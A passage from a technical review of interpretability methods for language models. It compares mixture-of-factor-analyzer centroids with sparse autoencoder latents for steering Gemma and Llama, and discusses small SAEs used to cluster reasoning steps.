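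As a second control, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyzer, which is one region with as many directions as each MFA region has. It matched the MFA on RAVEL but scored only 35% on multiple choice in both models. City attributes are therefore accessible through regions alone or through a few shared directions alone, so success on RAVEL doesn't favour either view of activation space.

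The researchers take the 35% as support for local structure, but PCA is a counterexample in their own table. It also uses directions shared by all activations, yet it scores 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it beats the MFA. The single factor analyzer may have had too few directions (25 or 50). The pointer seems to require enough continuous coordinates, whether local or global.

### Steering with centroids and latents

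Steering means changing an activation to make the model write about a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues compared MFA centroids with SAE latents at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 250 randomly chosen units per layer. For this they used their large MFAs, trained on general text. The two methods follow different rules. With a centroid μ, the activation x moves part of the way towards it:

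x → (1 − α)x + αμ, with α between 0 and 1

With an SAE latent, the experimenter adds a multiple of its decoder direction d:

x → x + αd

In both cases the model continues the words "I think that". The researchers swept α over a range of values and sampled eight continuations for each. GPT-4o mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best value of α, and this mean is low if either rating is low. The researchers also tried subtracting each SAE latent's direction, which gave the latents extra attempts.

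MFA's median score was roughly twice the SAE's on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama. It scored higher because its steered text expressed the concept more strongly, though the text was slightly less fluent. The number of centroids made no consistent difference, and 1,000 worked about as well as 32,000. Both unsupervised methods scored lower than ReFT-r1, which learns its directions from labelled examples, and lower than telling the model what to write about.

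Layer 8 of Llama, where the SAE's reconstruction error was implausibly high, was again an exception, and MFA did relatively poorly there. Steering uses only the SAE's decoder directions, so a mistake in feeding activations to the encoder wouldn't affect it. The steering result therefore fits the suspicion that the high error came from a flaw in the reconstruction test rather than in the SAE.

The choice of rule matters at least as much as the choice of dictionary. The researchers tried both rules on a separate sample of 100 units at layer 18 of Gemma, with these mean scores:

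| Unit | Move towards it | Add it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid (32,000 regions) | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.195 |

When both methods add a vector to the activation, the SAE performs better. Shafran and colleagues reasonably conclude that a centroid represents a location, not a direction. But a raw centroid includes the large component that all activations share, and adding that component again pushes the activation out of its normal range. Subtracting the overall mean from the centroid before adding it would test more fairly whether clusters also provide useful directions.

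Each method also had to produce its own set of concepts, and a broad theme is easier to produce than a narrow one. As with the interpretability fraction, the MFA descriptions were new and the SAE descriptions came from Neuronpedia, so a poor description could again lower a good latent's score. Giving both methods the same list of concepts, as AxBench does for detection, would remove this problem.

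K-means centroids should be easy to add to the comparison, because Shafran and colleagues already computed them to initialize the MFAs. The patching examples from Qwen suggest k-means centroids can work, at least when they completely replace an activation's direction. If the initial centroids steered as well as the trained ones, the benefit would come from moving towards a cluster's average rather than from the more elaborate model.

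### Small SAEs as a way of clustering

An SAE can also be used to cluster activations. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to get a short list of the kinds of steps that reasoning models take, such as restating the question or doing arithmetic. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the models' reasoning, which gave 430,122 vectors per model, and trained TopK SAEs on these vectors with only 5 to 50 latents and an L0 of 3. They labeled each position in the text using only its strongest latent, which is a one-hot code.

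Language models described the categories and rated each set of categories for how well the sentences fitted them and how distinct they were from each other. Ten to twenty categories seemed to be enough. As a check, a person labelled 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels. Eight of the person's labels agreed fully with the automatic ones, six agreed partly and one did not agree.

Venhoff and colleagues report no comparison with k-means, although they wrote in an early version of the paper that other clustering methods would probably work similarly. They trained a separate steering vector for each category, because SAE directions explain variance and may not cause a behaviour. The vectors push an ordinary base model to reason like a model trained for reasoning, and the SAE's label determines which vector to apply. The steering doesn't use the SAE's decoder directions, so k-means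 labels could directly replace the SAE's labels, which supports the guess that other clustering methods would work similarly.

In two model pairs, steering with the right categories closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model on two sets of maths problems, compared with 20–28% for randomly chosen categories. One category label from a list of about 15 can therefore be enough to choose a useful intervention, even though it would reconstruct the activation very poorly.

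These small SAEs also look unusually stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained one with 15 latents five times, and on average 93% of the latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They cite about 30% for large SAEs. But they also found that cosine similarities between decoder directions within a single small SAE tended to be close to 1. If that holds even partly for this SAE, a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold with almost any latent in the other run. Comparing the labels that two runs assign to the same sentences would avoid this problem, and the same measure would show how closely k-means agrees with either run.
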